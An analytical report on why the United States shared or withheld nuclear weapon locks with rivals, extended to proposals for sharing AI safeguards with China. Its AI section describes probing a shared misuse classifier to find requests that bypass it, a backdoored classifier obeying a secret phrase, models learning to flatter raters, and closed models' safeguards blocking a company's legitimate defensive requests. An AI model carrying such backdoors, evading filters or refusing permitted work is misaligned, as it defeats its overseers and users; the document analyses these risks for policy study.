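India had less need than Pakistan for locks to keep its army under control. Civilians ran India's weapons program and kept the military largely at a distance, whereas Pakistan's army ran the weapons and, for long periods, the country. India also seems to have stored its warheads apart from their missiles. But its refusal to discuss the matter ruled out one way of making help for Pakistan acceptable, which was a joint program for both rivals that some American officers had designed in the 1990s.

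### Lewis and the supporters of transfer

Supporters of giving Pakistan locks worry most about insiders. McDermott (2009), in *PALs for Pals*, an article in a Pepperdine University journal, cites two plots in which serving officers working with al-Qaeda came close to killing President Musharraf. Following an earlier study, she asks why anyone should trust the officers who protect the warheads if the president could not trust those who protected him. Two Pakistani nuclear scientists had also met Osama bin Laden. McDermott regards the legal obstacles as leftovers from the Cold War that Congress and the administration could remove.

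The insider threat is the best argument for a lock, since fences and guards do little against someone who is allowed inside. But McDermott overstates the case when she says PALs make unauthorized detonation virtually impossible. A PAL only delays a disloyal insider, and it gives no protection if that insider is one of the people who hold the code.

Lewis opposes giving Pakistan detailed PAL designs. He thinks simple precautions already made the stored weapons about as secure as they could be, and that the real danger was a crisis with India in which Pakistan assembled its weapons and sent them into the field with fairly junior commanders. Normal security routines would then break down, and the commanders might receive the codes in advance in case India cut their communications. He argues that American aid could make such a crisis more likely. If Pakistani generals thought American visitors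 had learned where the weapons were, they might move them early, or keep a few assembled weapons hidden from their own accounting system.

He therefore wanted the United States to respect Pakistan's limits, plan an end to the aid and focus on relations between Pakistan and India. He also thought that constant American alarm was counterproductive, partly because Pakistan's leaders learned from it that they could turn worry about their weapons into money and diplomatic help.

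The crisis that Lewis fears most, with assembled weapons far from their bunkers, is also the one in which a tamper-resistant lock would help most. His best answer to this objection is that a lock does little once the codes have gone out to the field. That is probably true in the days just before a war, but it is less convincing earlier in a crisis, when weapons might already be on the road while the codes are still at headquarters.

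On balance, Lewis makes the stronger case against supplying hardware and detailed designs, because Pakistan would have refused the hardware and trying to supply it could have done harm. His argument does not apply to a general explanation of the technology. Pakistan wanted one, according to Feroz Khan, and providing it would not have shown Americans where any weapon was.

### Short-range weapons and the conflict of May 2025

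Pakistan moved toward a riskier force without any American locks. In 2011 it first tested the Nasr, a short-range missile meant to deter a sudden Indian ground attack. Kidwai said that some Indian officials had been looking for a way to fight a conventional war without triggering Pakistan's use of its larger nuclear weapons, and that the new missiles took away that option.

A weapon meant to stop a fast-moving tank column has to be near the border before the column arrives. There it is easier to steal, easier for India to destroy and harder for headquarters to control. A commander who expects to lose it within the hour also has a reason to fire it. In 2016 Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that she had confidence in Pakistan's nuclear security in general, but that battlefield weapons could not be made as secure once deployed. Kidwai had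 said the year before that the central authorities kept operational control of all nuclear weapons and left only day-to-day administration to the armed services. That may be true in peacetime, but nobody outside Pakistan knows what would happen to the codes in the first days of a war.

Pakistan and India fought again in May 2025, in their sixth military crisis since their 1998 nuclear tests. President Trump said American mediation had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war". But Yusuf and Zeb, who studied five crises from 2001 to 2025, found no public evidence that Pakistan took any of the steps needed before it could use a nuclear weapon. They regard missile tests and threatening statements as noise, meant largely to get the United States to restrain India.

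Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he is not a detached observer. The study also leaves out the Kargil crisis of 1999, the one in which American officials say they did see preparations. Unconfirmed reports from 2002 described missile movements and unusual activity around nuclear sites. Still, if the weapons stayed in storage in May 2025, that is an encouraging sign of Pakistani caution, but it also means that the controls on dispersed weapons, which outsiders know least about, were not tested under the hardest conditions.

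### A new nuclear command

In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to create the post of Chief of Defence Forces, which the army chief, Asim Munir, holds. The amendment also provided for a National Strategic Command under an army general. On 24 July 2026 the prime minister promoted Aamer Raza to four-star rank and made him its first commander, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). The Malaysian outlet Astro Awani describes the command as the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons in *Pakistan namakan panglima Markas Strategik Nasional baharu* (2026).

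The National Assembly then passed a law on the defence forces and an amendment to the 2010 act that governs nuclear command on 20 August. *পাকিস্তানের সামরিক কমান্ডে বড় রদবদল, নেপথ্যে কী?* (2026), in the Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin, reported that neither was on the day's original agenda and that the cabinet had approved both only that morning.

Under the older arrangement, a decision to use nuclear weapons needed consensus in the National Command Authority, a group of ministers and military chiefs. The prime minister chaired the group and cast the final vote. A lock enforces such a rule only if the code cannot leave headquarters without the group's consent. If army officers alone hold the codes, the lock will stop a rogue captain but not the army's leadership. The reforms have strengthened the army's formal position, and the location of the codes is not public. Having a single commander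 could make control simpler and faster in a crisis, but it could also make it easier for a few officers to act without the civilians.

It is not publicly known whether the United States still helps Pakistan with nuclear security, and the original program was classified. Pakistan has its own center for training nuclear security staff and more than 25,000 people working on the security of its arsenal, so it probably needs American fences and goggles much less than it did in 2001. An outside expert might still help by trying to break a Pakistani lock, but Pakistan has more reason to refuse that than any other kind of help.

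## Why some transfers happened and others did not

The United States described its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union in a speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis. It refused to give the locks to Pakistan while it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. Most explanations of this uneven record concern the giver's motives, such as the fear of rewarding states that build the bomb. Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that the technology matters too, because some devices are much harder to share than others even when the giver is willing. His article is the main systematic test of why states share or withhold such help.

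### Seat belts and automatic brakes

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares a seat belt with an automatic braking system. A carmaker can copy a seat belt from a description, but engineers building a braking system have to know how its sensors behave in heavy rain and which false alarms to ignore, and they learn much of that by practice. Such know-how, called tacit knowledge, cannot be fully written down and is passed on by working together.

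Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives an example from Iran's uranium program. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information about centrifuges, but many of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and a drop of sweat can wreck a rotor that turns at least 60,000 times a minute. A visitor from a working centrifuge plant could probably have told them immediately to wear gloves.

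A modern permissive action link (PAL) presumably involves many details like how to keep a tamper sensor from reacting to routine maintenance. American engineers learned these details by working on secret warheads. To pass them on, an engineer has to talk freely enough to be useful without revealing how those warheads work. Ding argues that this takes trust, which engineers build by working together. He therefore expects states to share complex devices only where robust technical cooperation already exists, while simple ones can spread without it.

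He tests this on four cases, using 20 interviews and archival documents.

| | Little technical cooperation | Robust technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Soviet Union, 1961–1963: shared | None of the four cases |
| Complex technology | China, 1990–1999, and Pakistan, 1998–2003: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

All four cases fit this explanation, and people who ran the exchanges describe a similar process. Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *The Human Dimension*, call personal relationships and trust integral to the American work with Russian laboratories. Participants may overrate how much their own friendships mattered. Hecker also describes a Los Alamos plan to build trust with China through joint work on subjects such as environmental science and nuclear waste. That plan is better evidence than participants' recollections because it shows that the laboratory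 acted on the belief that trust mattered.

### What other explanations predict

Four other common explanations are that the giver weighs its own costs and benefits, that it follows the law, that it favors its allies, and that it helps wherever the recipient's command system looks weakest. The table shows what each predicts for Ding's four cases.

| | Soviet Union | China | Pakistan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
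| **What happened** | Ideas shared | Locks withheld | Locks withheld | Security technology shared |
| Complexity and cooperation | Share | Withhold | Withhold | Share |
| Costs and benefits | Share | Withhold | Unclear | Share |
| Law | Ideas yes, locks no | Ideas yes, locks no | Ideas yes, locks no | Unclassified work yes, locks no |
| Alliance | Withhold | Withhold | Share after 2001 | Unclear |
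| Weak command system | Share | Unclear | Share | Share |

Alliance is the weakest explanation for why some transfers happened and others did not. It can account for the depth of American help to Britain and France, but not for American decisions about the Soviet Union, which was the main enemy, or Pakistan, which was a partner from late 2001.

The recipient's command system does not explain the Pakistani case, because Washington withheld PALs even though many of its own experts thought Pakistan's arsenal was vulnerable. A state's command system better explains whether that state wants the technology. Britain, for example, trusted its submarine crews and showed no interest in PALs. But lack of demand cannot explain why Washington refused China and Pakistan, since both reportedly asked for the technology.

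Weighing the benefits of a transfer against its political drawbacks explains these decisions much better. An accident in Moscow's arsenal could have led to the destruction of the United States, so helping Moscow was worth some political trouble. But this explanation can easily be made to fit opposite outcomes. If Washington had given Pakistan locks in 2001, the fear of terrorists would have explained that decision as well as the fear of rewarding proliferation explains the refusal.

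This explanation also depends on somebody having weighed the decision, which may not always have happened. In 1971 John Morse, a Pentagon official responsible for European affairs, wrote about safety talks with France: "I find it hard to understand why we have not pressed this matter before." Ding quotes this to show how obvious such help seemed to some of the people involved. The remark also suggests that some help came late only because nobody had pushed for it. Something similar may have happened to China's requests in the 1990s, on which no formal American decision is known.

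The law best explains the form the help took, since all four outcomes were legal. But the same rules applied to Russia and China, so the law cannot explain why American engineers tested warhead container alarms with Russian counterparts but not Chinese ones.

One argument against the legal explanation is that the United States gave Pakistan fences and detectors even though its own lawyers had reportedly found such help illegal. This shows that officials could set aside a strict reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for that kind of equipment, but not that they could have done so for PALs. The Atomic Energy Act's rules on Restricted Data and weapon parts are a further obstacle to sharing PALs, and they do not apply to fences.

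Law and complexity are also hard to separate as causes, because explaining the locks that are hardest to explain would reveal the most secrets. Most evidence that complexity blocked a transfer is therefore equally good evidence that the law did.

### Problems with the test

Pakistan is the case that fits the theory least well. If Feroz Khan is right that Pakistan wanted only the concept of a PAL, it was asking for the kind of help the Soviet Union had received in 1962, which should be easy to share without much trust. Ding counts Pakistan as a complex case because American PALs had become complex by 1998, but the early switch with a four-digit code was no harder to explain then than in 1962. The complexity of a transfer depends on what the two sides choose to discuss as well as on the device.

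The outcomes are also judged by different standards. The Soviet case counts as a success because the Soviet Union received an idea, while the Chinese and Pakistani cases count as failures because neither country received a lock. By the 1990s, however, Chinese and Pakistani engineers could read the general idea in published American studies, and as far as is known none of the three countries received a lock. The difference is that Soviet scientists could also question Americans who had official approval to answer. The theory implies that such a conversation with China or Pakistan would have been easy, so withholding it needs a political or legal explanation.

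The Russian case has a similar problem. *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), the U.S.-Russian agreement behind the work, refers in its preamble to safety and security in dismantling warheads. The best-documented results were systems for monitoring containers and controlling access to them. These systems were complex enough to support the theory, and years of contact plainly helped, but sharing them did not require anyone to explain the inside of a warhead. The case shows that rivals who work together can share advanced security technology, but whether they could share a modern PAL remains untested.

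China's place in the table is less certain than it looks. The Energy Department began training Chinese specialists in 1984 to measure and account for nuclear material. By July 1994, Hecker reports, five of them had completed extended stays at American laboratories, and they went on to build the foundation of China's national system. This complex security technology passed from person to person, as Ding describes. The work was civilian, so it does not contradict his account of the weapon laboratories. But it suggests that technical cooperation with China was weak on weapons, largely because of the State Department's limits, and not in general.

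The engineers seem to have got on well. Hecker found his hosts in 1994 candid and "much like us". The distrust that stopped them from going further was mostly in Washington. Technical cooperation is therefore not fully separate from politics as an explanation, because a government lets its engineers meet a rival's only if it wants to help that rival. Ding could fairly reply that Russian and American engineers needed more than a decade, and the Chinese never had that long.

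Russia's contacts with China suggest that cooperation alone doesn't lead to a transfer. Hecker reports that a Russian team went to Mianyang in May 1993 to calibrate sensors for high-pressure experiments, but the published record of the two countries' long relationship contains little on security or safety. Published sources may miss the most sensitive work, but if they are roughly right, two groups of engineers can know each other for decades without sharing locks because nobody in charge has asked them to. Ding's theory allows for this, since he treats cooperation as crucial for complex transfers but does not claim it is sufficient.

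The main problem is the small number of cases. Moscow was the recipient in both cases of sharing, so anything that set it apart from Beijing and Islamabad, such as the size of its arsenal, fits the four outcomes as well as the theory does. A yes-or-no factor whose values were set by coin toss would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes, and someone who tried 20 unrelated factors of this kind would have about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. Ding did not choose his factors at random, and researchers can learn from interviews whether officials reasoned as he supposes. But the pattern in the table adds little to the evidence from interviews and documents.

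Equality between the two sides is one of the more plausible rival explanations. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, and China about 45. Hecker says that Americans worked with Russians as peers, while China "would clearly have more to learn". Lev Ryabev, who oversaw the Russian side, says in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2023) that both sides had to benefit, because otherwise "there would be suspicion". An exchange between equals is easier to defend at home and gives each side something to lose by cheating. Equality might therefore explain why the Russian work went so far. It cannot explain the disclosures of 1961–1963, when the Soviet Union gave nothing back, but the United States gave up very little by making them.

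Britain and France would make useful additional cases because, unlike the Soviet Union, both were American allies. Britain worked more closely with the United States on technical matters than any other country did, and could legally obtain American weapon parts, yet it took no permissive action links (PALs). American officials were ready to give France "negative guidance" on warheads, telling French scientists when they were on the wrong track, even though they doubted that the law allowed it. Both cases suggest that what governments wanted mattered at least as much as how hard the technology was to explain.

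On balance, the theory explains well why a modern lock is so hard to hand over, but it is weaker on why the United States chose to help one state and refuse another. The theory would have much stronger support if American files from the 1990s showed that officials wanted to help China with locks and gave up because the laboratories did not know each other well enough.

By late 2026, no one seems to have published a direct reply to Ding or a new test of his cases. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and summarizes Ding's finding without retesting it. Other papers claim more than the historical evidence supports. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) repeats that the Soviet Union received "basic designs" for PALs, for which there is little evidence. RAND's *How Might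 the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites cooperation with the Soviet Union on PALs as evidence that earlier contact between experts can be critical. That lesson fits the work with Russia in the 1990s, which did not concern PALs, but the disclosures to the Soviet Union are the one case in which Ding thinks little earlier contact was needed.

### Did the help reduce the danger?

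Ding's study explains why governments gave help, not whether the help worked. Even a trouble-free transfer can leave the world no safer if the recipient never installs the device or responds by keeping more weapons ready to fire.

There is little evidence of the transfers' effects. Nobody has shown that American information led to the Soviet locks, or how many thefts the equipment in Russia and Pakistan prevented.

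The best before-and-after observation comes from China. When Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, first toured the China Institute of Atomic Energy in March 1994, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". He says they have changed dramatically over some 40 later visits, and his background gives that account some weight. But the institute's president told him it did no defense work, and his observations are not direct evidence about who can fire a Chinese missile. China also became much richer and took a larger part in international nuclear bodies over those thirty years, which may explain some of the change.

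The absence of accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosions is almost no evidence of whether better use controls helped. The nine nuclear-armed states have held their weapons for roughly 500 years in total. If the chance of such an explosion were 1 in 1,000 per state per year, the chance of seeing none in 500 years would be about 61 percent. If better controls everywhere had halved the risk throughout, it would be about 78 percent, so a record with no explosions is likely in both cases.

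Researchers would do better to study smaller failures, which are more common. Useful records would include:

- the results of exercises in which a team tries to get past the locks or alarms, before and after the aid arrived;
- logs of alarms, failed inspections and staff removed after vetting;
- the dates on which each site received equipment and began to use it;
- how many weapons were assembled, dispersed or on alert in the years before and after.

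Russia offers the best chance of a proper comparison because the United States improved Russian sites in stages, so researchers could compare sites that got equipment early with similar ones that were still waiting. Readiness figures would matter just as much as failure records, because failures at each site could fall while the number of weapons on alert rose. The Russian Defense Ministry presumably holds most of these records, but it has little reason to release a list of its own security failures.

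## Proposals to share AI safeguards with rival states

In 2020 Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress. Applied to AI, the basic case for sharing is that a rival's system could cause an unintended war or disaster, so the United States might gain by helping the rival control it.

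An AI safeguard is a technique that prevents misuse of an AI system or unauthorized action by it. (Nuclear inspections are also called safeguards but are unrelated.) Its task is usually harder than that of a permissive action link (PAL), which only checks whether a code is correct. A chatbot that can explain to a doctor how a virus spreads can also explain it to a terrorist, so its safeguard often has to assess what a person is asking for and why.

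### A lock for autonomous weapons

NSCAI's early recommendations on cooperation were about allies. CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China* mentions a proposed working group with allied countries. The commission addressed cooperation with rivals in its 2021 report, in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

The commission expected Russia and China to test their AI-enabled weapons less than the United States did before fielding them, and feared that such weapons would spread to terrorists. It wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to pay for research on standard ways to stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming autonomous weapons. The United States could then, "if appropriate", share these methods with Russia, China and possibly other countries.

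This proposal is closer to the original PAL than any later one. A drone that won't take off without a code has a lock in the ordinary sense, and an American could explain the idea in a speech. Fitting the lock would be as awkward as fitting one to a warhead, because the supplier would need to see the drone's software. The readiness effect would also apply, since commanders will be more willing to send drones to the front if they know that an enemy can't use captured ones.

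In an endnote, the commission cites the PAL as a precedent and says the United States shared the technology with Moscow in the 1970s, but the known disclosures were of ideas rather than technology and came in 1961–1963. The commission doubts that AI has an equivalent technology that would make accidental or unauthorized escalation less likely without also making the system a much better weapon.

That doubt is about capability spillover, which occurs when a technique meant to make an AI system safer also improves its general abilities. Nuclear locks do not have this problem, because a lock does not make a warhead's explosion any larger. Locks can still have the readiness effect, but an AI safeguard can cause both problems at once by improving the system and making its owner bolder.

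The commission's other ideas for dealing with rivals did not involve giving them anything. It suggested an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave near each other, modeled on the 1972 agreement on naval incidents, and "automated escalation tripwires" to keep such systems from escalating a conflict without a human decision. It thought a ban on autonomous weapons would be impossible to verify because inspectors would need to see the weapons' code at short notice. But it wanted research on weapons that keep tamper-proof records of their actions, which inspectors could later spot-check.

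### Four risks and four subjects

By 2025 researchers were asking a more practical question, which was what kinds of AI safety work rivals could do together without helping each other too much. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues answer it in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They start from four risks:

- The work could advance AI capabilities globally, including dangerous ones. A state may object to this even if everyone gains equally, because it wanted to be the only one with the new ability or wanted nobody to have it.
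- It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular, for instance by giving the rival access to a leading state's knowledge or computers.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak.
- It could give one side openings for harm, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in software that both sides use.

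The paper then considers these risks in four areas where people have proposed or begun international work. These are verification mechanisms, which let one party check another's claims about an AI system; protocols, which are agreed statements of good practice; infrastructure, which means the computers and software that safety researchers use; and evaluations, which test what a system can do and how safe it is.

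| Subject | Global capabilities | Rival's capabilities | Sensitive information | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Little effect in most cases | Little effect if the claims concern facts both sides know | Inspectors may learn about chips or site security | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Little effect | Minimal effect | Avoidable with a careful choice of topic | No direct access, but a state can bend standards in its own favor |
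| Infrastructure | General tools may also speed up ordinary AI research | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on how much each side reveals of its own systems | Misuse of shared computers, tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect effects | Some tests teach ways to get more out of a model | High for hacking, low for bias or false statements | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

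Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues favor verification and protocols. They favor verification because it confirms a claim already made. If a government says it used a certain amount of computing power to train a model, a method for checking the figure doesn't make the model any better. Confirming that a rival used the dataset it named reveals much less than finding out what data it used. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

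Exceptions include formal verification and hardware checks. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, and it can uncover properties that the system's developers did not know about. Hardware checks may require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips.

Protocols are well suited to sharing because they set out what both sides already know. The paper's examples include company safety frameworks, a common definition of an "AI incident", and standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The weight standards are most like a fence around a warhead store. The two countries would agree on what good protection requires, but each would build its own, so neither would learn where the other's is weak. Joint reviews of the science have a precedent in the 2024 international report on AI safety, in which the United States,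 China and 28 other countries took part.

Evaluating AI models jointly with a rival is risky because testers have to get the best performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it is. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A rival that learns such a technique from a joint test can use it to improve its own systems.

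The two favored subjects are low in risk largely because they would transfer so little, and neither would put a safeguard into a rival's AI system. Verification resembles the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which let each superpower measure the other's test explosion but made no warhead safer. A protocol is closer to a public speech or expert advice. The analysis is therefore a good guide to where rivals could start, but it does not show that they could share an equivalent of the PAL. It also leaves the benefits of each subject for later work, and a riskier subject might still be the better choice if it prevented more accidents.

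### RAND's case for avoiding technical subjects

RAND, a research organization Matheny was running by then, was more cautious in its January 2025 commentary on working with China. It recommended avoiding technical matters and instead discussing subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

Its main reason is capability spillover, which it says can happen in three ways. First, some techniques are directly useful for both purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would get better ratings. The same method can teach a model to respect free speech or to follow Communist Party ideology. Second, some techniques can be repurposed. For example, a test that measures how well a model hacks can also help train it to hack. Third, safety research sometimes produces insights that help ordinary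 development. A few discoveries from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, have inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be particularly useful to Chinese developers, because American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips.

The commentary also warns that better "seatbelts and brakes" could encourage Chinese organizations to take more risks with AI. A slightly safer but still unreliable system might be put in a weapon where the older version would not have been trusted. RAND concedes that nontechnical help can have the same effect, since a company with a good risk management plan may also feel readier to deploy.

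One objection to withholding these techniques is that China's researchers will discover most of them anyway. RAND answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a fair reason to withhold an unpublished training method, but not a method that Chinese engineers can already read about.

RAND also expects the United States to learn from China about incident reporting, whereas few supporters of sharing nuclear locks expected the United States to learn from the other country. All three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how a reporting system might work.

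Both analyses recommend protocols and incident reporting. They differ less on technical work than they seem to, because RAND does not discuss verification. Its objections are strong for the examples it gives, which are training methods, capability tests and interpretability, but much weaker for a device that only confirms how many chips a data center is running.

### Three techniques compared

The four kinds of help in the nuclear cases have rough equivalents in AI. A government can let its researchers publish a method, or send experts to answer questions. It can supply a filter that operates outside a rival's model, as a fence surrounds a warhead. It could also help train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, which is like fitting a lock inside a weapon and would require access to the model's weights. How much the recipient gains depends on the technique, as three examples show.

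Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a published training method, so a recipient can already read about the idea. An expert could add tacit knowledge, such as how to write instructions for the people who rate the answers and how to notice when a model has learned to flatter them. The recipient's system would become more capable as well as safer, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues use RLHF as their example of this spillover. The recipient could easily trust the method because it would write its own code and choose its own raters.

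A **misuse classifier** is a separate, usually smaller model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks any that look dangerous. Describing the idea reveals almost nothing, but a recipient of a finished classifier can test it privately with millions of requests until it finds some that get through. Those requests may also work against the supplier's own classifier if it is similar. Sharing nuclear locks raised the same worry, that a rival would learn to defeat American ones. The worry is more serious with classifiers because a rival can try without stealing a weapon.

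The classifier does not make the main model more capable, but it can have a readiness effect by making the company more willing to deploy the model widely. Suppose a powerful model with a million users gives 100 dangerous answers a month, and a classifier that blocks 95 percent of them cuts the number to 5. If the company then feels safe enough to open the model to 30 million people, and misuse grows in proportion, the number rises to 150, which is more than before the classifier was added.

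The recipient would also have reason to distrust a finished classifier. The supplier could have trained it to allow any request containing a secret phrase, and ordinary testing would probably never find the phrase. Pakistani officials similarly feared a hidden "kill switch" in American locks. The recipient could avoid the risk of a hidden phrase by training its own classifier from a description, but it would then have to collect its own examples of dangerous requests.

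Even a classifier built in good faith may block legitimate users. In September 2026 Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council about an attack on his company by OpenAI's models that summer. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Delangue's team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

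Open models are also the main limit on what a classifier can do. A company can use a classifier to screen a model that runs on its own computers, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one. Sharing classifiers would therefore do little to safeguard the models that Chinese companies release openly.

A hardware-based verification mechanism, installed in or beside a data center's chips, could record how much computing a training run uses and sign the record so that another government could check it. If the device is inside the chip, the two sides have to discuss the chip's design. Some proposals avoid this by using devices that work regardless of the type of chip. Inspectors might still learn how the building is guarded.

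Such a device leaves the AI system's abilities unchanged, but it is the hardest of the three to establish trust in because both governments have to trust it. The country with the data center may suspect that the device spies on its work or can switch off its chips, while the other country may suspect a hidden flaw that lets the host report false figures. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest developing such mechanisms in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. This would help with the software, but a government would still need to check that the installed device matches the published design.

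| | What the recipient learns | Do its system's abilities grow? | Can it trust the gift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published training method | Little from the paper, more from experts | Yes | Yes, because it builds its own version |
| Misuse classifier | Little from a description, a lot from a finished copy | No, but it may release stronger models more widely | Only if it trains its own |
| Hardware verification | Possibly details of chips and site security | No | Only if both sides can inspect the design and the device |

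None of the three does everything a supplier would want. The training method is the easiest to give and trust but has the most spillover. The hardware has the least spillover, but it prevents misuse only by helping to enforce an agreement that the two governments would first have to reach. A classifier shared as a description seems the closest to an AI equivalent of the PAL. Like the first American locks, it can be added to a finished system and explained without revealing much, and the recipient can build it alone. It would suit a company that keeps its model on its own computers and wants to stop misuse, but it would not stop a government from misusing the model on purpose.

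### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks have so far covered warnings and promises. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The talks had modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

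In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees the agreement as part of a growing international consensus. A speaker on a podcast from Lawfare, an American law and national security publication, said that as far as anyone knew, President Trump had not withdrawn from it.

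The statement carried out part of what the commission recommended in 2021. Like the first article of the 1971 accidents agreement, it commits each side to control its own weapons but does not require either to share techniques or let the other check compliance. The commission had argued that such a promise could still help, because a country has less reason to automate its launch decisions if it believes its rivals have not automated theirs.

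After the Geneva meeting, the two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg points out that Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

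At a summit in Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) used "AI". This difference could cause confusion over the incident channel if either government thinks "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced systems.

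The channel could help in the same way as the 1971 agreement. If an AI system built in one country attacks computers in the other, a quick message might keep the victim from treating it as an act of war. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. Joint monitoring would go further than notification, because the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident and what evidence to show each other.

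Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

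Someone would have to work out the details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the two countries need agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions. Without them, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". The nuclear work with Russia in the 1990s supports this, since it depended on laboratories that could run projects for years after the presidents had met.

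Some proposals involve more countries. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council in September 2026 to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Verification mechanisms would be useful for the independent checks, but a government could sign up to all four without giving a rival any safeguard.

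### What export controls allow

American law is less restrictive about AI safeguards than about nuclear locks. AI has no legal category like Restricted Data, under which an idea is secret from the moment someone has it. The Commerce Department's export rules also generally exempt published information, so an American researcher can post a training method online where Chinese engineers can read it.

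Private help is more likely than publication to need permission, although conversation is a better way to pass on tacit knowledge. Export rules can require a license to share unpublished technology or software with people in certain countries, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check export and sanctions lists before working with partners in a rival state. An American engineer who answers a Chinese company's questions about a classifier might need a license for advice that she could legally have published.

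The rules on models have also been unstable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A typical misuse classifier would have been far below the rule's threshold, but helping to train a frontier model to refuse requests could easily have involved weights the rule covered.

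Hardware is the hardest case, because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and tightened the restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. If American companies can't sell China the chips, they can't build verification devices into them. China could put devices on its own chips, but it would have to let a rival examine hardware it developed partly to escape American control. Loosening the chip restrictions was one of Xi's main requests in September, so China might ask for chips in return for accepting verification. American officials would then have to decide whether a better view of China's AI development was worth helping to speed it up.

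Other countries may see safety as an excuse for such restrictions. Pakistan told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries and presents as a way to share AI with the developing world. Free safeguards might address part of Pakistan's complaint, but countries that want chips and models are unlikely to accept them as a substitute.

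### Has anyone transferred a safeguard?

No government is publicly known to have given a rival state an AI safeguard, either as a finished tool or through private technical help. The agreements of 2024 and 2026 provide for statements, meetings and warnings.

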